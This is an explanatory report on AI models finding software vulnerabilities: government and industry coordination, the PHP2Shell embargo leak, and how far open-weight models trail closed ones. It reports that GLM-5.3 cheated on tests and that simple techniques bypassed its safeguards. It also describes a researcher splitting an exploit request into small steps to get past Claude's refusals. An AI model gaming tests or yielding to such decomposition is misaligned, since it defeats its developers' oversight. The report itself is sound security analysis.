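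Gold Eagle is the government's clearinghouse. The White House announced it on July 14, 12 days after the deadline for forming it, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Treasury houses it, with support from CISA and the Defense Department, and it was already operating when announced (The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*).

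The White House (2026) promised to receive and patch vulnerabilities "at a speed and scale never seen before". The software that CISA described in August is more modest. Jamison (2026) explains in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* that it takes in reports produced with AI, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE, where CISA's staff work with the software's developers as they did before. CISA says Gold Eagle is an additional way to report flaws and doesn't replace the work of private organisations.

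In the example, Gold Eagle could combine the five companies' reports into one case, but only if all five sent their reports there. If one company wrote to Akrites, another to Athena and a third directly to the maintainer, the maintainer would still receive several reports of the caption flaw. Poireault counted five new private coalitions and initiatives announced within about two months, so the coordinators now have to work with each other to remove duplicates. Akrites says it will work with government efforts but doesn't explain in its launch documents whether that means exchanging unpublished reports.

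Companies also need a reason to trust the clearinghouse. In July the government had not said who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that Gold Eagle's success depends on whether industry is willing to share findings with it. Experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. That goal seems realistic, since a clearinghouse can compare flaws across many products even if it can't speed up volunteers' work.

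### How the money compares

In 2025, Brundage asked for $2.4 billion over three years from government, philanthropy and industry combined. Later commitments are hard to compare with that figure because they fund different things.

| Source | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle | Existing resources and grants, no new sum |
| Akrites | Membership fees, seed funding and lent engineers, no sum announced |
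| Linux Foundation security grants | $12.5 million |
| Chainguard | $50 million and 100 engineers |
| IBM and Red Hat's Project Lightwell | $5 billion and 20,000 engineers |

The last two rows come from Tech Newsday's *Chainguard joins push to protect open-source software from AI-powered vulnerability hunting* (2026). Lightwell alone is more than twice what Brundage asked for, but Máirín Duffy, an engineer at Red Hat, told Poireault that the project's mission is to meet the needs of Red Hat's business customers. Some of its repairs will probably benefit everyone, but a volunteer project can't apply to it for a salary. The sum also comes to $250,000 per engineer, roughly what a year of an engineer's time might cost, so much of it could be wages the companies would have paid anyway.

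The $12.5 million in grants that the Linux Foundation announced is closer to what Brundage had in mind, and it is about 0.5% of $2.4 billion. AI companies have added far more in credits for their models. The credits help with finding vulnerabilities and writing patches, but the projects mostly complain about a shortage of people.

### Results by November 2026

Akrites collected its thousands of reports before its platform was ready. In August members' experts were about to test the platform's security, and Robinson expected it to start accepting automated reports in September. The number of flaws fixed does not appear in Robinson's interview or the launch documents. In November Chainguard's website still described Akrites as "spinning up" its response team, though that wording may have been out of date.

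Athena has published more numbers. Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches* reports that Chainguard had patched flaws in 500 projects by the launch. Chainguard began disclosing flaws in September, and by late November its website gave a total of 21,175 "validated zero days".

These are Chainguard's own counts of work inside the coalition. A patch in a private build protects members, but the original project may not have accepted it, so a count of fixes accepted upstream would be more useful. The 21,175 is about three and a half times the number of findings that outside firms had confirmed for Anthropic by November, but Chainguard's page doesn't explain how the company validates a finding. The page also mentions flaws that exist only in old versions. If the total includes those, some of the 21,175 aren't zero-days in the usual sense.

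The White House said in July that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse had begun to receive and prioritise vulnerabilities. CISA released the reporting software in August and a new version of VINCE in September. The official announcements contain no figures for reports received, flaws confirmed or patches distributed, so by late 2026 the government had given outsiders no way to judge whether the clearinghouse made repairs faster.

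In its letter, Akrites promises to measure success by how many systems have installed a patch, not by how many patches exist. This is the right measure, but it is hard to collect because nobody has a list of every product that contains a given library. None of the three schemes has included it in its published results.

### If someone steals the list

A store of unfixed flaws is valuable to a thief, who could choose the ones that best suit a particular target without having to find them first. Akrites' letter calls an undisclosed flaw in a widely used package "in effect, a weapon", and Athena may hold thousands of them.

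The finders keep their own copies of the reports, so a shared store adds another copy that could be stolen. Suppose each of the five companies has a 2% chance of having its reports stolen in a given year. If the caption flaw stays unfixed all year, the chance that its report is stolen from at least one company is about 10%. Adding a shared store with the same 2% risk raises this to about 11%. But if shared handling halves the time to a fix, the chance falls to about 6%. For a single flaw, then, the faster fix reduces the risk by more than the extra copy increases it. The calculation leaves out the main danger, which is that one break-in at the shared store would expose thousands of flaws at once.

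A store can reduce the damage by holding less information. Recognising a duplicate requires the flaw's location and the type of mistake, but not a way to exploit it. Staff need the input that triggers a flaw while they check the flaw, but could then delete that input or move it elsewhere. Deleting old cases once a fix is out does little for security, because the dangerous entries are those for unfixed flaws.

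The US government now keeps more of this information on its own systems. Carnegie Mellon used to host VINCE for CISA. *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026) reports that CISA hosts and manages the replacement, VINCE-NT, itself. Since November 17, anyone submitting a vulnerability report to CISA has had to use the new system, according to CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*.

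Government systems are attractive targets. In November the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network took systems offline after a break-in and had not disclosed what information the attackers might have seen (DiMolfetta, *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*, 2026). There is no reported link to Gold Eagle, and the break-in is little evidence of how well CISA protects VINCE-NT. But it happened in the department that houses the clearinghouse, while the White House was reorganising its cyber staff after a change of leadership (Federal News Network, *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident*, 2026).

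### If a spy agency reads it

The NSA protects American government networks, but it also breaks into foreign ones, and unfixed flaws help it do that. Executive Order 14409 gives the agency a say in setting up the clearinghouse. The order does not ban the use of submitted flaws for spying, and it leaves the agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. The NSA may also get early access to new models, though under the order conditions should apply to their use.

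An agency could quietly exploit a flaw before the patch came out. It could also argue for giving that repair lower priority, which would be worse because everyone who used the software would stay exposed for longer. There is no public evidence that either has happened through Gold Eagle.

The scheme is voluntary, which limits what an agency could gain from it. A company can report a flaw to the maintainer and Gold Eagle on the same day, and the government then can't stop the repair by delaying its own handling of the report. The agency could exploit the flaw only until its targets installed the maintainer's patch. The risk is greater when a finder relies on the clearinghouse to contact the developers, as someone might if the developers don't answer email.

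Even the suspicion could make a maintainer in Europe or Asia hesitate to discuss an unfixed flaw with an organisation that shares information with the NSA, and companies with foreign customers may have to explain why they discuss flaws with it. The government could reduce this concern by publishing a rule against using submitted flaws in attacks and, after each fix, the dates on which it received the report and passed it to the developers. Outsiders could then look for unusual delays, but they couldn't tell from the dates whether an agency had used a flaw in the meantime.

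## The PHP emergency of October 2026

In October 2026, close to 100 companies were secretly preparing to fix two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, when word got out. Researchers had found the flaws, known as PHP2Shell, in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. OpenAI called them "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" (Constantin, *PHP2Shell*, 2026).

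Either flaw could let an attacker run code on a web server without a password. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), from the non-profit organisation that pays some of PHP's developers, explains both flaws in general terms. PHP limits how much memory one request to a website may use. In one flaw, if a request reached this limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as complete. In the other, a serious error at the wrong point left PHP using memory that had belonged to an earlier request.

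### A problem PHP's developers already knew about

*php2shell*, a report by Calif, the security firm that first reported the flaws, traces them back more than 20 years. In 2004, the researcher Stefan Esser found a related flaw and thought publishing an exploit would be too dangerous. A public bug report in 2020 described a seemingly harmless effect of running out of memory. In 2024, PHP had its first outside security audit in years, and a PHP developer noticed signs of the memory-limit problem itself while fixing an issue from the audit.

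The developers drafted several repairs. Each would have broken existing websites, given attackers new ways to crash a server, or forced changes to many third-party extensions. The security team made decisions by consensus, and its members couldn't agree. Nobody had shown that an attacker could use the problem to run code, so other work came first, and the repair stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this delay a structural failure.

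The Foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026. When Calif began its own audit on July 30 under Patch the Planet, using GPT-5.6 Sol, it expected to find nothing critical because so many others had already audited PHP with AI. But its researchers asked questions based on Esser's old findings, and within days they had the pieces of an attack on WordPress, the popular website software. They kept looking and found two better routes.

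Calif reported the first flaw on August 11, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying mistake that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, followed on August 24. The repair became the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security.

The models therefore contributed mainly by proving that the memory problem could be exploited. PHP's developers had known about it for two years, and a working exploit ended the argument over whether to fix it. This audit was useful to the defenders because the models could write exploits, the same ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

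### How word leaked

The embargo, the agreement to keep the flaws secret until release day, held for more than two months. On Friday, October 16, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, the company behind Athena, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says the company found the same flaw that night using its own tools and a frontier model with a basic prompt. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports that Chainguard received the full details the next day and helped test the fixes.

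Rumours spread on Monday, and by Wednesday morning attackers had a good deal to work with.

| Time (UTC) | What became public | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| October 20, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers | Two unpublished flaws existed |
| October 20 | PHP's advance notice | Both were critical, and a fix was due at 14:00 the next day |
| October 20 | A video Calif published by mistake | The attack worked on a number of targets, plus some details |
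| October 21, 07:41 | Chainguard's repaired builds | The fix, in compiled form |
| October 21, 13:40 | PHP's official release | The fix in source code, with advisories |

At least one leaker didn't know about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif deleted its video, but that copies kept circulating and sped up other people's attempts to build an exploit.

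PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day, to October 21. They couldn't release it immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix. They reserved the right to release it earlier if details came out or attacks began, according to the advance notice quoted in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026). The notice gave administrators time to prepare, but it also confirmed to attackers that PHP was worth searching for vulnerabilities.

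Chainguard then published repaired builds about six hours before everyone else. Lorenc said it did so because his company had found the flaw easily, much was already public, and other security companies had reported exploits in use. Nils Adermann, a board member of the Foundation, replied that those reports described people probing and failing. The two also disagree about whether Chainguard told the group.

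Barnes seems right to argue that no embargo could survive if probing were enough to end it, because someone is always probing. Chainguard's users gained a few hours, while everyone else waited for a fix that attackers could already study. No successful attack is known from that interval, though, and the leaks might have led a capable attacker to the flaw anyway.

### Release day

People who couldn't install the fix had no complete workaround, according to *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Barnes, 2026). Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and CISA called for immediate patching in an alert that day.

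Many administrators get PHP from a Linux distribution, a hosting company or a ready-made software image rather than directly from its developers. They spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the repaired package and how to tell whether it had arrived (InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026)). EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports that a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages.

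Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them (15%) ran versions too old to receive fixes, and only 85,000 ran the newest versions available before the emergency. Not every address was necessarily vulnerable. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never be patched.

### Attacks, but no known wave of break-ins

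Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the release. Whoever made it may have found the flaws independently, but the attempt came a day after Chainguard's tip, so it could also have been someone who had heard a rumour or a researcher testing. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out.

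It is less clear how often these attackers succeeded. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) described the flaws as "now being actively weaponised". But on October 30, Whittaker judged in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (2026) that a wave of website hacks had been "largely averted".

*PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described worse damage in early November, with a headline in which the exploit "ravages servers". The other reports don't support a claim that strong, but they can't rule out less visible damage, since an intruder can install a hidden way back into a server and wait months to use it.

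Several things may have held the attackers back, though there is no good way to tell how much each mattered. Administrators patched quickly or closed their sites, and OpenAI says that Cloudflare and other companies had prepared protections in advance. The flaws were also harder to exploit on some servers than others. When PHP ran inside the Apache web server, the memory-limit flaw worked with default settings, before any of the website's own code had run. On PHP-FPM, another common setup, the attack depended on what the website's code did.

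Another flaw became public two days after the release, and a fix took about four weeks (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). On November 19, PHP released patches for seven critical flaws, one of which existed because the October repair was incomplete (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

### Why a fix or a hint helps attackers

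Suppose someone posts that the image library from earlier has a serious flaw in how it handles text. An attacker can now skip the code for colours and compression and search only the parts that read captions and titles. The attacker also knows that the search is worth continuing. Normally, someone searching a well-tested program can't tell whether there is anything left to find, so they may give up after a few days.

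The patch narrows the search further, to the lines that changed. Turning those lines into an exploit used to take an expert hours or days, and many people didn't bother. Louis Nyffenegger, the founder of PentesterLab, argues that with models, trying takes almost no effort (PentesterLab, 2026). An attacker can ask a model to explain a change and, if the answer is wrong, ask again. Nyffenegger describes two cases from July 2026, one in the Java library Fastjson and one in WordPress, where other people built working exploits before the original researchers published the details.

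Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argues that embargoes protect users less than they did because AI agents can turn public clues into working exploits before a release. Projects therefore need to patch and release faster, he argues (as summarised in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026). Open-source projects are especially exposed because they do so much of their work in public.

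The PHP case supports part of this. Chainguard needed one night after a vague tip, and public attempts at an exploit appeared within hours of the leak. Yet the secret lasted from August 11 until mid-October, which gave the developers time to design a difficult repair. Secrecy protected PHP's users until a hint got out, then became unreliable almost immediately. A hint was likely with close to 100 companies involved.

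### Three responses and what they cost

**Faster releases.** PHP released the fix 71 days after Calif's report. The 30-day deadline that Anthropic will apply from January would have expired on September 10, almost six weeks before the release, unless Anthropic had agreed to an extension. A faster release would have left less time for a leak. But the fix affected parts of PHP that nearly every request uses, and even after ten weeks it turned out to be incomplete. With less testing, it might have had more gaps or broken more websites.

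Fixing vulnerabilities quickly also takes people. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. The largest delay came from deciding on a repair rather than writing it, and PHP's developers could have saved two years by choosing one of the imperfect repairs in 2024. The security team is now moving towards majority decisions, which should help with the next hard choice but will sometimes mean overruling a developer who has spotted a real problem.

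Maintainers have sometimes hidden a security fix among unrelated edits. Nyffenegger thinks this no longer works, because a model can check every changed line, even when there are thousands. He suggests making fixes less revealing by doing preparatory work in earlier releases, removing the general technique an attack depends on instead of correcting one line, or presenting the fix as a routine clean-up.

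Removing the technique is the most attractive of these because it may also stop attacks that use other flaws, though it usually requires a bigger change. A disguised fix has a worse drawback, because administrators look for security warnings when deciding what to install first, and without one they may leave the update for months. It could also mislead the people who review the code about its purpose. Nyffenegger doubts that projects can solve the problem without giving up some of the transparency that makes them open source.

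**Checks for fixes that never reached a released version.** A project usually has a main branch, where developers work on the next version, and several older versions that people run. A fix on the main branch protects those people only if a maintainer also copies it into the older versions (backporting). If the maintainer forgets, those versions still contain the flaw, while its fix is visible in the project's public history.

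Roi Nisimi of Orca Security searches automatically for security fixes that projects have not backported. In Bressers's 2026 interview, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, he says the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability, and many of the changes cite a security advisory number. But backporting is mostly manual work, because only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Some projects have a label to mark changes for backporting but never use it.

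Nisimi puts the number of results from these scans in the thousands. Some may not be exploitable, but a maintainer has to check each one. Attackers can run the same search. Even so, this looks like the least work of the three responses, because the patch already exists and a project can check its own history before anyone else does. It conflicts with disguising fixes, because a fix not marked as a security change is easier to forget.

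### Would attackers have found the flaws anyway?

Defenders found PHP2Shell and released a fix before any known mass attack, but there would have been no emergency that week if nobody had looked for flaws. The fix also left the owners of unpatched servers worse off, because attackers can now learn from it exactly what is wrong with those servers. If Cisco's estimate is right, half of the vulnerable systems could remain unpatched. For their owners, the search was worthwhile only if attackers would soon have found the flaws without help.

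Three reports in two weeks of August suggest that the flaws had become easy to find, but this evidence is limited because Calif and OpenAI belonged to the same programme, Calif began from Esser's old work, and Chainguard had a tip. The flaws may still have been hard to find, since they had been in PHP for more than a decade and earlier AI audits apparently hadn't produced a working attack. However, Esser's research and the 2020 bug report were public, so an attacker could have started from the same place as Calif.

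Hosting and security companies could get better evidence by searching recorded traffic from before October 16 for requests that match the attack. A match from before August would show that somebody already had the exploit. Finding no match would prove little, because attackers use a flaw this valuable sparingly.

Researchers could also give PHP's code from July 2026 to models that attackers can obtain and that finished training before the release. They would run each model many times without a hint and many times with a hint about the memory limit, then compare how often it found the flaw and at what cost. If the models rarely found the flaw without the hint, the leaks and the patch gave attackers most of what they needed to find it.

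The simplest evidence may be the number of people outside the embargo who reported the memory-limit flaw between August 11 and October 16. The PHP security team could publish that number, because it already groups reports that have the same underlying cause. Since July 1 it had worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Several reports of the flaw from outside the embargo would be a strong sign that attackers were close to finding it too.

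## How long defenders have before others get comparable models

Attackers' chances of finding the PHP flaws without help depended partly on which models they could use in the summer of 2026. Defenders' lead is the time between when they first use a capability and when attackers can use it too. For Mythos Preview's capabilities, that lead had begun by March 26, when Anthropic found the wolfSSL certificate flaw.

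### When a lead ends

The end of the lead is harder to date, because attackers can gain access in several ways:

- A rival company builds an equally good model. The original developer then can't keep the capability scarce by itself, but attackers gain little if the rival restricts access too.
- A developer releases such a model to the public with safeguards. Attackers can try to get around them, but the developer can watch for misuse, ban users and repair weak safeguards.
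- Someone publishes an open-weight model that is just as good. Attackers can run it where nobody monitors them and retrain it so that it stops refusing. Nobody can withdraw it.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| April | GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards |
| By June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 | The public, with safeguards, until Anthropic switched it off three days later |
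| June | GLM-5.2 | Anyone (open-weight) |
| By early September | GLM-5.3 | Anyone (open-weight) |
| November 4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone (open-weight) |
| December 1 | Amazon Ergo | Anyone (open-weight) |

OpenAI came close to Mythos Preview within weeks, and some early comparisons found GPT-5.5 equally good at cyberattacks. According to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, some of those comparisons used an earlier version of Mythos Preview than the one Glasswing's partners received. Others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. On harder tests, Mythos Preview was clearly better at writing exploits.

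Anthropic released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, 63 days after Glasswing began. GLM-5.3, an open-weight rival from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, came out about five months after Glasswing began and can build complete exploits without human help. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tried.

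GLM-5.3 is probably not quite as good as Mythos Preview overall. It built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco (2026), *GLM-5.3*, in Spanish), though a difference that small could be due to chance. GLM-5.3 also scored lower on Epoch AI's wider set of cybersecurity tests. The security company Irregular saw it succeed at multi-stage attacks, but in separate tests the model broke the rules to reach some of its correct answers (Pogorelec (2026), *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

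Attackers don't necessarily use a model as soon as they can get it. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites. This is only weak evidence of safety, because someone who runs the model privately leaves no record with its developer. After the PHP emergency and other serious disclosures in October, Lambert (2026) suggested in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the heavy workload of security teams could be a sign that the system was working.

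### How far behind open-weight models are

Lee and Barry (2026) published Epoch AI's estimate on October 16 in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. They used an index that combines scores from cybersecurity tests, about 15 in June, into one scale. Most of the tests measure how well a model builds exploits.

GLM-5.3 scored 160. The closed models with the nearest scores were GPT-5.4, released in March, with 157 and GPT-5.5, released in April, with 162 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best closed models therefore passed GLM-5.3's level in March or April, six to seven months before the estimate. Mythos Preview scored 165, and by October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, so a gap of two or three points may not mean much.

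The estimate counts back from October 16, about six weeks after the weights of GLM-5.3 became public, so the gap at the model's release was closer to five months. Measured this way, the gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result in July with its own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

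AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few network simulations and none include defenders who fight back. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. Lyptus Research found a gap of 5.7 months on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

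The gap is smaller on general benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it at 93 days on December 3. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on an index of general ability. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that was Claude Fable 5.1, which was released 64 days before Kimi's weights and was 93 days old on December 3.

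Raschka's figure is a poor measure of the defenders' lead. It covers all kinds of work, and open-weight models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity than in most. It also starts from a model's public release, so it leaves out any earlier period when only selected defenders had access. It shows that open-weight models have caught up with Fable 5 in general ability, with Kimi K3.1 Pro scoring higher and Amazon Ergo about the same. This doesn't show whether either is as good at cyberattacks as Mythos 5.

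Some people thought the lead was over much earlier. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep such capabilities from attackers.

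That was not yet true in June. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks at the time, but CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The claim was still sound as planning advice, because GLM-5.3 came out no more than about ten weeks later, about as long as PHP's developers took to release their fix.

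### AISLE's test with small models

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, argued within days of Glasswing's launch that the model mattered less than the system around it. If so, anyone with a good system could already have done much of what Mythos Preview did, and defenders' lead was small from the start.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (Fort, 2026), AISLE's founder describes how the company tested small, cheap models on the flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. AISLE isolated the code that contained the flaws and gave it to the models, which recovered much of the same analysis. All eight models caught a memory error in the operating system FreeBSD, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. One of the eight uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, a tiny fraction of what the largest models use.

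The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. The forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that only one of the eight models recovered it fully, and one other got partial credit. AISLE had given the models the faulty function itself, often with a hint about what kind of mistake to consider.

This is much easier than searching a whole project. Suppose the image library from the earlier example has 5,000 functions, and only the one that copies captions is faulty. A small model detects the flaw whenever it is shown that function, but it also wrongly flags one in ten of the sound functions. It would get a perfect score if a tester showed it only the faulty function, but a search of the whole library would produce about 500 false alarms along with the real flaw. Checking them at half an hour each would take 250 hours.

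In a real search, the mistake may also be spread over several files, and the model has to work out whether a stranger's image can reach the code at all. False alarms were a problem in AISLE's test, where about half of the models that had found the flaw still reported it every time they were shown a repaired version of the code.

AISLE replied that a good harness can supply the right code and context automatically, and tested this with a simple program that scans a whole project. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the program repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, even with the 3.6-billion-parameter model, and also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. The new bugs are better evidence than the original test because nobody had told the models where to look, but they don't show how many false alarms a person had to discard for each real flaw.

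### New flaws from ordinary models

Better evidence for AISLE's side comes from Niels Provos, a security engineer who described his experiments on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. Provos himself added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998. He built an open-source harness and ran it on that code to see whether ordinary models could find the mistake.

In his harness, one agent directs the search. It reads a journal of what the other agents have tried, but not the program itself, and decides which specialist to send next. Because the notes are on disk, each agent can start afresh without losing earlier work. The agents first form a theory by reading the code, then test it by running a small part of the program. Running the whole system takes more effort, so they do it only for promising theories.

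Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the OpenBSD mistake but couldn't run the operating system to prove it. Provos then had to guide a stronger model, Opus 4.6, to reproduce the crash. This was a weak test of whether the models could search for vulnerabilities, because he had chosen the code. The improved harness later found previously unknown vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects.

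One of these was an 18-year-old memory error in a library that many internet-facing systems use. GLM 5.1, an open-weight model older than GLM-5.2, found it without human guidance. Searching a medium-sized project cost about $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus. GLM 5.1 cost roughly as much as Sonnet and needed more text to reach the same result.

The model still mattered. A smaller version of the open-weight model Qwen could not run the search, and Provos used a stronger closed model to work out how serious the 18-year-old flaw was. GLM 5.1 was too large for an ordinary workstation, so it ran on its developer's computers. A harness can't make up for every weakness in a model, but in 2026 at least one open-weight model was good enough to find serious flaws when used with a harness.

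For many flaws, defenders with Mythos Preview had little or no lead in discovery. Epoch AI reached a similar view in June. Among 21 organisations, including Glasswing partners, published high and critical vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing's credits also paid for a lot of extra searching, which may explain part of the increase. No good public test of discovery could separate the effect of the extra searching from that of the model's ability.

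### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

Mythos Preview was much further ahead of other models at building exploits. Two of the tests behind Epoch AI's index measure this skill directly. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gets a description of each flaw and earns points for each of 16 steps towards running the attacker's own code. ExploitGym has 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs, and a model scores only if its exploit runs the attacker's code. ExploitGym switches off the standard protections, so an exploit that succeeds there may not work on a normal computer.

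On the index as a whole, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos Preview also completed one of AISI's simulated attacks, called Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model AISI had tried failed all ten.

This skill also helps defenders confirm suspected flaws. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages at finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Both save time for the people who check reports.

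Safeguards can keep defenders from benefiting from a model. Claude refused when Provos asked it for an exploit to confirm the severity of the 18-year-old flaw. He then divided the work into seven smaller steps, and Claude completed two before refusing again. Those were enough for him to report the flaw as serious, but an attacker with an open-weight model would not have had to stop there.

The lead therefore depends on the task. It was close to zero for finding many kinds of flaws. For turning flaws into exploits as well as Mythos Preview does, it was about five months by Anthropic's account of GLM-5.3 and more than six months by Epoch AI's stricter index. People also cite these estimates when debating whether developers should delay releasing open-weight models.

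### Five months against the time repairs take

Five months is plenty of time for a flaw that gets immediate attention. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch the serious Mythos findings they had fixed by May. If Anthropic had reported a flaw on April 7 and the patch had come out two weeks later, users would have had more than four months to install it before GLM-5.3 appeared.

Few flaws were fixed that quickly. In November, open-source projects had a backlog of flaws reported by Anthropic. To clear it in five months, they would have to patch about 205 flaws a week, nine times the recent rate. As of May, Microsoft's SharePoint group planned to start fixing its important flaws in August, perhaps a month before GLM-5.3 came out.

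Installing a patch can take longer than defenders' entire lead. Brundage gives an average of 491 days for hospital equipment. At that pace, a patch from April 21, 2026 would reach a device in late August 2027, almost a year after attackers got GLM-5.3.

A public patch can also end defenders' lead on the flaw it fixes early. Ament and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that attacked Firefox by studying its public fixes, cost roughly $1,000 per release. In July 2026, the Zero Day Clock project calculated that the first known attack came on average eight hours before a flaw became public, compared with 21.5 days afterwards in 2025 (IT Brief New Zealand). That average covers only flaws with known attacks, and a few exploited long before publication can lower it sharply, so it doesn't mean that defenders are usually too late.

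New closed models partly renew the defenders' lead. In October the best of them scored 11 points higher than GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index, so defenders who used them could do things that attackers with open-weight models could not. But while flaws found with last spring's models wait to be fixed, open-weight models catch up and attackers become able to find the same flaws.

Defenders could use the remaining time to run the best open-weight model on the same projects and fix the flaws it finds before others. At Provos's cost of about $30 per search, searching each of the 680 projects that Anthropic had contacted by November five times would cost around $100,000, though large projects would cost more. Flaws that can be found this cheaply should not wait months for a fix. Attackers could still find flaws that these searches missed, since another run might reveal them.

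## Whether finding flaws first leaves attackers with fewer

Long before language models could look for flaws, security researchers were arguing over whether looking for them helps. The answer depends largely on how many flaws a program contains and how often different people find the same ones.

### Rescorla's case against searching

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security researcher Eric Rescorla made the sceptical case by comparing what happens when a defender finds a flaw with what happens when an attacker does. If a defender finds it, attacks begin when the developers publish the fix, because many users take months to install it. If an attacker finds it, there are also secret attacks until somebody notices. But if the defender had never looked, perhaps nobody would have found the flaw, and there would have been no attacks.

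Let r be the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw anyway. Searching then reduces the expected damage only if:

r × (secret damage + public damage) > public damage

Suppose the attacks after publication do three times as much damage as the secret ones. Then r has to be above 75% for the search to be worthwhile, even if the search costs nothing.

Rescorla estimated r from public records of flaws disclosed between 1997 and 2002, assuming that people find flaws in random order. If searching was using up the supply, people should have found fewer flaws in a piece of code as it aged. Rescorla grouped the flaws by the year they entered the code, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Combining all the data, which exaggerates any decline, gave a half-life of about 2.5 years, meaning that people would find half of the remaining flaws in that time. The data were also consistent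 with no decline, in which case r would be close to zero.

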